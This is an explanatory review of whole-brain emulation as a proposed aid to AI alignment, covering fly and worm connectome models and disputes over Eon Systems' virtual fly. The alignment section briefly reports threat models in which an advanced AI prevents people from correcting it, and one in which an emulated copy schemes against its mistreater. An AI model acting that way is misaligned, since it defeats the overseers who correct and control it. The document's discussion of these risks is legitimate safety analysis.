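# Whole-Brain Emulation and AI Alignment Research: Feasibility, Timelines and Safety

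## What whole-brain emulation is and why it is proposed for alignment

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan one brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the copy were good enough, the model would think and behave as that brain would. Science fiction writers usually call this "uploading". Nobody has yet managed it, even for a worm. According to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), no existing brain model is fully accurate biologically. The idea still interests people who worry about advanced AI, because a copied person would be powerful software that started out with human values.

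### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells. When enough signals arrive together, it fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, which travels along a thin fibre to other neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, a fruit fly roughly 100,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and acts on proteins in the receiving cell, making that cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in how strongly they affect the receiving cell. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that software found 523 million synapses in a single cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, a volume with about 120,000 neurons.

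A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals such as *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

Plasticity is the way synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience. Learning and new memories depend on it. A brain model whose synapses never change, known as a frozen-weights model, might keep the original brain's skills and memories, but it could not learn anything lasting.

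### Scanning and the functional model

Making an emulation requires a functional model and a scan that records the structure and molecular state of one brain. Known high-resolution methods scan the brain after death and destroy it in the process. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes.

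The functional model is the set of rules for how neurons and synapses respond to input and change over time. Researchers work these rules out from living tissue by recording neurons while an animal does something, or by switching chosen neurons on and off with light and watching how the rest of the network reacts.

A scan alone shows that two neurons touch, but not how strongly one drives the other or how quickly the effect fades. Much of this depends on proteins in the cell membrane, which electron microscopy mostly fails to show. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue that included the mathematician David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) and Anders Sandberg, Dalrymple complained that people often leap from "the membranes and synapses do the work" to "their shapes and connections are all we need". He guessed that at least dozens of very different kinds of membrane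 protein matter to how a neuron processes information. Many models can therefore fit the same wiring diagram, and they may behave differently.

The rules without a scan are also insufficient, because they describe neurons in general and would produce a generic brain without any particular person's memories. Recordings of brain activity don't solve the problem either. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, and they expect single-neuron recording of whole mammalian brains to stay extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They plan to learn how structure maps to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply that mapping to scans of larger brains. A human emulation would depend heavily on whether the mapping also holds for human brains.

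### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail.

A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But the diary holds far less information than the writer's brain, so if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. A whole-brain emulation would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there is none.

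The distinction between simulation and emulation comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which also states it formally. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t and I its input. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a function g gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own rule F simulates the brain if it produces the same output, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

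Probably no brain model could pass this test if it is read strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original can grow until the two behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. That is surely enough to ask of a copy, since the emulation would then do something the original might well have done.

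A model can belong to the right category and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, and they reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the animal's neurons. Schons sets a demanding minimum for a "biologically faithful" emulation: a verified wiring diagram, detailed models of each neuron, diverse cell types, synapses that grow and disappear, the chemical systems that adjust whole networks at once, millisecond timing and a virtual body.

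The difference between the two matters in practice for alignment. A good imitation of a careful researcher may work in familiar situations but fail in new ones, which is where people would want the researcher's judgement. Participants in the 2023 dialogue raised this objection to one proposed shortcut, training a large AI model to predict brain activity directly.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007. One of their central claims is that emulation needs little understanding of the brain as a whole. Builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. In principle, they could copy an intelligent brain without learning why it is intelligent.

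It is hard to choose which parts to model, because neurons consist of molecules, and molecules of atoms. Sandberg and Bostrom's answer depends on what they call scale separation, which means that small-scale details hardly affect large-scale behaviour. A programmer can emulate an old computer, for example, by copying its logic and ignoring the currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so their small-scale details can't be ignored. The brain can be emulated if it has scale separation at some level of detail, but Sandberg and Bostrom concede that the project is infeasible if no such level exists.

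They laid out the candidates on a ladder of eleven levels, adapted from one that the workshop participant John Fiala had introduced.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Functional modules, brain regions, or the average activity of neurons and groups of neurons |
| 4 | The spikes of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | All of that, plus ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
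| 6 | All of that, plus concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7–9 | All of that, plus proteins, gene expression, and how proteins assemble and where they sit |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, and finally quantum interactions |

Models near the top of the table need less computing power but far more understanding of the brain, because their builders must know what a whole brain region computes. Models near the bottom rest on better-known physics but need enormous computers. In an informal poll at the workshop, participants settled on levels 4 to 6, although two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll is weak evidence, because the group was small and already interested in the subject. No experiment had settled which level is needed, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

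The roadmap divides the work into three capabilities: scanning, translating the scan into a software model, and the computation to run that model along with a simulated body and surroundings. In 2008 the hope was that a good enough scan would also reveal function, and Sandberg and Bostrom made demonstrating this one of their milestones. The 2025 list from Zanichelli and colleagues makes recording function from living brains a major task of its own, alongside mapping brain structure and "emulation and embodiment".

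Sandberg and Bostrom also defined grades of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity without being any particular person. An "individual" emulation resembles one person's brain more than any other brain and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. A still higher grade requires the emulation to fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some human job. They mostly set this last grade aside because it is hard to define, but it is the one that matters for alignment, because an emulated researcher would be of little use if it could not do research.

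### Today's field

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably below 5,000 even when neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. They acknowledge that these numbers are hard to estimate precisely.

Most of these people are not doing alignment research. Many want to understand how perception, memory and decisions arise from neural circuits. Clinicians hope for a quick way to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. The 2025 report lists several motives, one of which is to build AI that might be easier to align because its architecture mirrors the brain's. Researchers in some related projects want to build something different. The Brighter Side of News, in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, describes a review by Ruohan Zhang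 and colleagues of "digital twin" brains, which would stay linked to a living person through repeated measurements. Zhang's team expects to build these from incomplete microscopic maps, statistics and whole-brain imaging. Such a twin might be useful to a doctor but still fall far short of a copy that could keep running independently of the person.

### The alignment problem and the hope placed in emulation

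Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct accord with what people intend or value. Training shapes a modern AI system's behaviour, and developers do not write its aims line by line. For many kinds of advanced AI, it is unclear what goals the system would have, if any, as 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* notes. People can fix a wrong aim in a weak system, but a system more capable than people at most things might pursue one too quickly for anyone to intervene, or prevent them from intervening. The most pessimistic writing, including *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, predicts that superhuman AI will wipe out humanity. Others put the odds far lower, but they face the same technical problem.

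Emulation seems to offer a way to avoid specifying human values. If the copy is good, it has the person's values along with everything else. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats this as an existence proof, because scanning a person and running the copy faster would produce a more capable mind that wants very nearly what the original wants. The paper also cautions that a copy might plausibly scheme against an original who mistreated it.

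The proposals come in three forms. In the first, emulated researchers could do alignment research faster than biological ones. In the second, an emulated person could raise their own intelligence and become a superintelligence that people have some reason to trust. In the third, which *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests, emulated people could act as a guide to human values, cheap enough to consult constantly while others build AI. All three treat emulation as an intermediate step. Salamon and Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation as a platform for creating safe Artificial General Intelligence* describes it as something that may help people build safe AI but is "not a stable resting point".

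### Four conditions

Interest revived when many people came to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, sooner than they had before. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers together near Oxford to ask whether a concerted effort could bring emulation forward. The strategy was viable, on the organisers' account, only if AGI was not extremely close, if effort really could speed emulation up, and if the hurry did not create new risks or ethical problems. Their list takes for granted that the emulation works and that someone can pay to run it. With those assumptions made explicit, there are four conditions:

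1. The emulation must be faithful, so that it reasons, learns and judges as the person would.
2. It must arrive in time to affect how people build advanced AI.
3. It must be affordable to run, at a useful speed and in useful numbers.
4. It must be trustworthy, and safe to create.

Animal experiments give the most direct evidence of whether a model is faithful, because researchers can compare it with the living worm or fly. Success would not prove that the method works on a brain hundreds of thousands of times larger than a fly's, but repeated failure on a worm with 302 neurons would be a bad sign. Physiology helps show what a model has to include, and in particular whether a wiring diagram can capture memory and learning.

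Timing depends on two uncertain dates, the arrival of emulation and the arrival of AGI. Engineering estimates of the speed and cost of scanning indicate how large the job is. Forecasts of when emulation or AGI will arrive are weaker evidence, since nobody has a track record of predicting either. Whether emulation would be affordable can be calculated more directly, from the number of neurons, the computation each one needs, and the price of hardware. But the computation per neuron depends heavily on how much detail the emulation needs, a question the 2007 workshop answered by poll.

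No experiment can yet test the fourth condition, so the evidence consists of strategic, risk and moral arguments. Some arguments draw on what is known about human behavior. 80,000 Hours observes that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that it is unclear whether a person's motives would survive in a strange digital environment. Others concern how partial results might contribute to ordinary AI development, who would control the copies, and what moral obligations people would have to an emulated person.

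The conditions also conflict with one another. Adding biological detail may make an emulation more faithful, but it makes the emulation slower to build and more expensive to run. Filling the gaps with machine learning could save years, but *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* warns that each gap filled this way replaces part of the human mind, which was the reason for trusting the emulation, with something merely useful.

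## Experiments on worms and flies

### The worm

*C. elegans* should be an easy animal to emulate, since it is about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, researchers have built several computer models of a worm that crawls, but nobody has yet emulated the animal.

OpenWorm, an international open-science collaboration, is the best known of these efforts. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) wrote in *OpenWorm* that the project aims to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. One half of the software, c302, builds networks of model neurons, and the other, Sibernetic, simulates the worm's soft body and the fluid or gel around it. The project's 2018 overview, also called *OpenWorm*, describes how the team joined the two. It also says that simulating the whole animal is useful because researchers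 can knock out any part of it at will.

BAAIWorm (2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, follows a similar plan. Its builders linked detailed model neurons to a soft body in a simulated environment, and the virtual worm zigzags towards an attractant much as live worms do. A 2026 review, *From small brains to smart machines*, discusses a worm model of this kind and suggests it could replace some slow experiments on live animals.

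In *Dynamic Worm*, Kim and Shlizerman (2018) converted the activity of a model worm's nervous system into muscle forces and injected current into chosen neurons. The model crawled forward and backward and turned, but only when they stimulated precise combinations of sensory neurons and interneurons (the neurons between sensing and movement). This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had to find those combinations, whereas a live worm activates the right neurons by itself.

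The worm's wiring diagram has the usual gaps, and it doesn't even show which contacts excite the receiving cell and which inhibit it. Experiments that tracked how activity spreads through living worms show the diagram's limits more directly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites these experiments and concludes that wiring alone predicts the spread poorly, because worm neurons also signal to one another outside their synapses. A wiring diagram can't show a link between two neurons that communicate through a chemical drifting between them.

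### From the FlyWire map to a running model

Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging than those from the worm, even though the fly's brain has more than four hundred times as many neurons. Shiu and colleagues got surprisingly far with it.

They started from FlyWire, the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain. Its makers sliced and imaged the brain in the usual way, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Some of the map is predicted by software. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) explains that FlyWire uses earlier software to locate the synapses in the images and another program to predict which neurotransmitter each one releases.

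Shiu and colleagues gave all 127,400 neurons in their version of the map the same simple rule, the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Each neuron has a voltage. Input from other neurons pushes the voltage up or down, and without input it leaks back to a resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the voltage resets. Two equations describe the behaviour between spikes:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

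dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and v₀ is its resting value, −52 millivolts. g is the combined input from other neurons' recent spikes, which decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. T, about 20 milliseconds, sets how slowly v responds to that input. The neuron spikes when v reaches −45 millivolts, and then cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

The connectome enters through g. When neuron j fires, then 1.8 milliseconds later g jumps in every neuron i that j contacts, by a weight

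w = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts.

Ten inhibitory synapses therefore have a weight of −2.75 millivolts. The voltage itself changes much less, because g fades faster than the voltage can follow. Solving the equations with these constants gives a peak change of about a sixth of w. A resting neuron will fire only if about 160 of its excitatory input synapses activate at the same moment, or if a smaller number activate repeatedly in quick succession.

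The team tuned only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to roughly 80% of its maximum. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Every other constant came from earlier work on flies.

Whether a connection excites or inhibits in the model depends on the predicted neurotransmitter. If more than half of a neuron's output sites appeared to release GABA or glutamate, Shiu and colleagues made the whole neuron inhibitory. They made all other neurons excitatory, including the roughly 7% that appeared to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, whose real effects are more complicated. Treating glutamate as inhibitory is risky because it can excite or inhibit in flies, and about a quarter of the neurons use it. When the team switched glutamate to excitatory as a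 check, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

### What the fly model predicted

The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them. To imitate a taste of sugar, the researchers made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at random moments, at average rates from 10 to 200 spikes a second, and recorded which other neurons fired over thirty one-second runs. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest 455. MN9 responded, as it does in live flies. It also fired more strongly on the side opposite the stimulated neurons, which fits how a fly curves its proboscis towards food.

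As a control, the team then shuffled the connection weights at random and reran the simulation. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real weights, but in only one out of a hundred with shuffled weights. This shows that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring and that a network of that size doesn't produce it by default.

Researchers already knew of ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and trigger feeding movements. The model correctly predicted the sugar response for all ten and the feeding movements for eight. It was less accurate at identifying which neurons are necessary. Earlier experiments had found five that were, but silencing them in the model met the team's threshold of a 20% drop in MN9's firing for only three.

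The predictions that the researchers made before testing them are more interesting. Researchers had thought that taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e attracted flies to low salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, except when the sugar was strong. Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons with light in live flies and confirmed both predictions. A second set of tests used the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons connect directly to a key cell in it, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would robustly activate the cell, although the wiring alone gives reason to expect that both would. Recordings from live flies matched this prediction.

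The model's errors are also informative. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which has no effect in the model because all its neurons start silent. Another cell type, Usnea, is very important in real flies but has little effect in the model. The model leaves out neuropeptides, a type of chemical messenger. When the team disabled, in Usnea cells alone, a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

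### Is it 91% or 95%?

Both figures have circulated widely since March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, put this brain model into a virtual body. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the resulting fly. Human Progress quoted an announcement that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Gizmodo attributed a different claim to Eon, that virtual neurons match the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy.

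Shiu and colleagues listed 164 predictions that they could check by experiment, such as whether activating a certain cell type would move the proboscis. The results in flies agreed with 91% of them.

The 95% probably comes from one part of that list, a test of 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region. The team activated each type with light in live flies and watched for the movement that MN9 controls. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. It predicted no movement for the other 95, but 4 produced it anyway. The model was therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

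Neither number is as strong as it sounds. Only 14 of the 106 cell types moved the proboscis at all, so predicting no movement every time would have been 87% accurate. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. Shiu and colleagues were clearly aware of the problem, because they also reported an accuracy of 84% without this screen.

Gizmodo misreports the paper. The paper warns that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate and favors comparing broad differences between conditions. Neither number describes a virtual fly walking, since the 2024 model had no body.

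Still, 84% from a model with one tuned number is a real achievement. Wiring did well here and badly in the worm, perhaps partly because the fly tests were easier. They covered short, well-studied routes from a sensation to a movement, and mostly checked whether a neuron would respond. The worm studies measured how activity spreads from neuron to neuron.

### Vision, and the problem of many right answers

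In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model had 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Many of these cells do not spike, so the model used smoothly varying voltages. The team did not know how strong a single synapse was between each pair of cell types, or how quickly each type of cell responded, so they left these as 734 free parameters. They then held the wiring fixed and trained the network to estimate motion in video clips.

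A small decoding network read the answer from the model neurons. It received only their current activity, so it could not detect motion by itself. Detecting motion requires comparing one moment with another, and the connectome part had to make that comparison.

The researchers never trained the network on recordings from flies, so its agreement with 26 earlier studies counts as evidence for the model. They trained fifty versions and focused on the ten that did the task best. The median prediction of those ten was correct for all 32 cell types tested on whether they respond more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The best single version got 30 of the 32 right. The models also identified the T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark edges. When the team kept the wiring but set the free parameters at random, the models predicted direction poorly.

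The most worrying result for emulation concerns a neuron called T4c, which prefers upward motion in real flies. The fifty versions had identical wiring and had trained on the same task, yet they fell into three groups. T4c preferred upward motion in the first group and downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The group that matched real flies did best, but its error was less than half of one percent lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

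However, when the team kept only the versions with the right T4c preference, two of the cell types that feed into T4c also came out right. A scan plus a modest number of well-chosen recordings may therefore constrain a model much better than a scan alone. This is practical for flies, because laboratories can record from as many as they like, but it would be much harder for a human brain.

Lappalainen and colleagues assembled the circuit from partial reconstructions and repeated one standard pattern across the visual field, so the result also does not correspond to any individual fly.

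### Eon's virtual fly

Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking through a sandpit, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating a slice of banana, beside a display of flickering neurons. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (8 March 2026), Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal". He thought it showed how much of behaviour lies in the brain's wiring, and he presented the project as a step towards human uploads that would be aligned because they had a person's values. He acknowledged that Eon could not trace the motor neurons, because nobody had scanned the fly's body, and that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the code connecting the brain to the body, which was the new part of the work, and that the company was promising a mouse within two years.

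Two days later, Eon Systems published a far more careful technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It describes a system that combines published parts. The brain model comes from Shiu and colleagues, the visual system comes from Lappalainen and colleagues, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints that other researchers built from an X-ray scan. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model, runs the model, reads a few of its neurons and moves the body.

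Most of the neurons Eon reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A fly has over a thousand descending neurons, and Eon used a handful. Eon likens them to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, but whatever produces the movement, as the engine does in a car, comes from elsewhere.

| In the virtual fly | What the brain model supplies | What other software supplies |
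|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity in one type of descending neuron for forward speed and two for turning | The leg movements, from controllers trained to imitate walking flies |
| Grooming | A path from touch neurons, excited by virtual dust, to antennal descending neurons | The movement of the forelegs |
| Feeding | A path from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | Conversion of MN9's activity into body movement |
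| Seeing | Activity from the visual model, fed into the main brain model | Very little: Eon calls these signals "decorative", as they hardly affect behaviour |

People at Eon also had to decide how strongly a given firing rate should turn or speed up the body, and they concede in their post that they chose these settings by hand and somewhat arbitrarily. They also acknowledge that hunger, hormones, learning and plasticity are largely missing, and that nobody should take the result as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's full behaviour. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the announcement.

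Critics first objected to the role of the body. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that a body already able to walk will turn almost any signal into fly-like behaviour, even the output of a random generator. The setting adds to the problem, because the fly grooms when dust appears and eats when food appears. If only one action makes sense at each moment, a viewer cannot tell whether the brain model selected it. A few lines of ordinary code could produce much the same video.

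This criticism seems right about the video, but it would be unfair to extend it to the brain model. The 2024 shuffling experiment showed that the route from sugar to MN9 depends on the fly's wiring. Eon has not published the same experiment with the body attached. If the virtual fly still foraged and fed with a scrambled connectome, the video would be evidence only about NeuroMechFly.

Other scientists complained about the missing methods. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, said that Eon had "under-delivered", that the 91% remained unexplained, and that the fly does not fly. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University thought Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's brain, because the model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and connection strengths. That is slightly too harsh, since the model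 includes predicted neurotransmitters and uses synapse counts in place of connection strengths. But nobody measured the neurotransmitters or the strengths in a living fly.

Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge contacted him again. He conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" but argued that uploading comes in levels and that this was a minimum viable product. But by that standard, the 2024 brain model would already have been a partial upload, as would almost any model built on a wiring diagram. Shiu conceded more in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, where he agreed that the fly was not a "full blown copy" and said he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

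### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The article in The Transmitter was mainly about *The digital sphinx* (2026), a stunt with a serious purpose. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, and the fly walked. They had begun the work in December 2025 and rushed to release it two weeks after Eon's announcement.

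Worms have no legs, so the instructions for using the fly's six legs came from training, not from the worm's wiring. The worm network received sensory signals from the fly's body, and its parameters stayed fixed. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Brunton's team trained this converter by deep reinforcement learning, in which software tries many variations and keeps those that score higher. Movements scored higher the more closely they matched those of a real walking fly.

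The worm network probably served as a reservoir, a fixed network whose neurons respond to a changing signal in hundreds of different ways. A trained converter can usually combine these responses to produce the output it needs. Brunton and her colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. If so, the walking is evidence that the converter learned, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the brain model resembles any brain.

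However, they did not run the random network, and reviewers for the journal eLife noticed. One reviewer asked for versions with a random network, a shuffled worm connectome or some simpler system in the worm's place. Two others pointed out that worms move by rhythmic undulation and that walking is also rhythmic, so the converter may have been using a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. It might be much harder to get a worm network to navigate by sight. One of them also asked the question that matters most for emulation, which is how the team would have found out that the model was nonsense if they had used a fly's brain and had not known in advance.

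How strongly the sphinx counts against Eon's fly depends on how Eon built it, and the accounts conflict. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts. Eon's post describes hand-set links between brain and body, with controllers trained to imitate real flies. If the post is accurate, Eon's fly had no trained converter like the sphinx's, but its body could still walk without help from the brain. Srinivas Turaga, a senior author of the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that without published details it is unclear whether Eon's fly is any more accurate than a random network.

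For the same reason, the two 2024 papers are better evidence than either virtual animal. Shiu and colleagues tuned one number and used no trained converter. Lappalainen and colleagues did train a converter, but they judged the model on the responses of individual neurons, which the training had not rewarded.

### The male fly plays games

Maps of the fly have improved since FlyWire, which stops at the neck. A 2025 connectome, reported on by The Transmitter, adds the nervous system's links to the rest of the body. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who helped lead the work, described the earlier maps as "kind of a brain in a vat". In 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, with help from Google, released a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, which turns commands from the brain into leg movements. In principle, a modeller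 could now replace much of the borrowed walking software in a simulated fly like Eon's with circuits mapped from a real fly.

The public mostly saw the male fly playing video games. By mid-September, clips showed the connectome playing Beat Saber, a game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Others showed it running Doom, working in Minecraft and controlling a robot. Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about the overlap with AI, looked for the source code. Most of the demonstrations whose code he found did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly was trained so heavily on a single song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, programmers put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or used the connectome as one more network to train through. Mineault writes that in these projects "the connectome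 is beside the point".

A simpler reason to doubt that any of them is an emulation is that live flies can't play Doom. A model that plays it well has either learned something no fly knows or relies on other software to play, and either way it is less like the animal it supposedly copies. Mineault still enjoys the clips and thinks some real science may come of them, but he considers a full sensorimotor loop in an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

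### What would count as success

The field has no agreed test. Carboncopies is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge to supply one, and Eon says it is drafting a framework for grading fidelity. Their dispute and the reviews of the sphinx suggest what a reasonable test would include.

The easiest requirement to meet is a fair comparison with control networks. Builders would test a shuffled connectome, a random network and perhaps another animal's brain with the same body, training and task as the emulation. If these do as well, the behaviour is no evidence for the emulation. Any group with a working virtual animal can run these tests in software, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

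A model should also predict the results of experiments that weren't used to build it, especially those in which researchers silence or activate particular neurons. Shiu and colleagues' model has passed a limited version of this test for feeding and grooming. Longer tests would cover many behaviours, including ones that compete with each other. Builders would have to report the results in a way that doesn't make a model look accurate just because it predicts that nothing happens.

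Carboncopies puts most weight on the model's internal activity. It wants the model's neurons to fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as a living fly's, both when the fly is busy and when it is idle. The fly's internal compass would be a good first test. It is a physical ring of neurons that tracks the direction the fly is facing, and the active spot moves round the ring as the fly turns. Shiu and colleagues mention that a similar integrate-and-fire model has already reproduced this, so the test is within reach. Matching an idle fly is harder because the 2024 brain model is completely silent without stimulation, while a real brain is always active.

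A fly's behavior also depends on its internal state and what it has learned. A hungry fly and a full one react differently to the same drop of sugar, and a fly that has learned to fear a smell will avoid it the next day. An emulation should show the same changes without manual adjustment, but none of the fly models described here has the mechanisms to do so.

The last test is whether the model copies an individual, and the hopes for emulated researchers depend on it. A laboratory could train one fly to avoid a certain smell, leave another untrained, scan both brains, and ask someone who sees only the two finished models to say which fly was trained. The FlyWire images come from a single fly, but nobody recorded what she had learned, so there is nothing to check the model's memory against.

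## Physiology: what a wiring diagram leaves out

Shiu and colleagues' fly model mispredicted the behavior of the Usnea neurons, apparently because it left out neuropeptides. An emulated researcher would have to do far more than a feeding fly, such as follow an argument for an hour and remember it the next week. The scan or the functional model has to include any chemical processes these abilities depend on.

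Neuroscientists have not agreed on a list of these processes. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who builds AI tools for brain mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no consensus on what counts as "good enough". Davy Deng, from the same laboratory, wants at least the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves, in addition to the wiring diagram.

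### The argument from speed

A brain contains thousands of kinds of molecule, so the list of things to measure could become hopelessly long. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple sets out the standard argument for keeping it short:

1. People react to things quickly.
2. Individual neurons must respond faster still, since a reaction passes through many of them in turn.
3. Chemicals diffuse too slowly to carry signals at that speed, except across the tiny gap at a synapse.
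4. Everything else in fast thinking must therefore be electrical.
5. Electrical signals need a difference in voltage, and in brain tissue such differences exist only across membranes.
6. Fast thinking therefore depends only on what happens in membranes and at synapses.

The third step follows from the physics of diffusion. The typical time for a molecule to drift a distance x is

t ≈ x² / 2D

where D measures how readily it spreads. For a small molecule in watery fluid, D is roughly half a square micrometre per millisecond. Such a molecule crosses a 20-nanometre synaptic gap in under a microsecond. It needs about a tenth of a second to drift 10 micrometres, roughly the width of a cell body, and a quarter of an hour to drift a millimetre. If the argument works, builders can ignore gene regulation, the chemical tags on DNA and the cell's internal scaffolding.

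Dalrymple's own correction is that membrane proteins matter too. They convert a neurotransmitter into an electrical signal, shape and end the spike, and release the next dose of neurotransmitter. He wants to know the density of each important protein throughout each neuron, and he is about 70% confident that this will be an obstacle. Labelling so many proteins during a scan is itself a hard engineering problem.

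He gives about 30% for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Lisa Thiergart, another participant, pointed out that glia affect how synapses transmit signals and how fast neurons conduct them. Dalrymple replied that glia probably compute with their own membrane proteins, and that they are in the volume that has to be scanned anyway. Sandberg suspected that glia do a sizeable amount of computation, but slowly, so modelling them would take a lot of memory and less processing. Both percentages are one person's guesses in a conversation, and researchers have studied glia far less than neurons.

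The speed argument has a bigger gap, which a commenter called Tsvi pointed out. It is based on quick reactions, but most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes. By the formula above, a small molecule can drift about half a millimetre in that time if nothing absorbs it first, so slow chemistry has plenty of time to take part. Another commenter gave an example from the worm. When it adjusts to a new temperature, part of the learning happens in the signalling proteins inside a neuron. This takes several hours and requires the cell to make new protein. A model that tracked only voltages and synapses would leave this out.

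### Reading function from shape

Builders could avoid measuring most of these proteins if they could infer them from a neuron's shape. Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist at Princeton, has proposed a similar hypothesis. As Dalrymple describes it, the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, all neurons of a type behave in roughly the same way at every synapse, and geometry is enough to tell the types apart. If so, researchers could study each type once in living tissue and look up its properties whenever it appeared in a scan.

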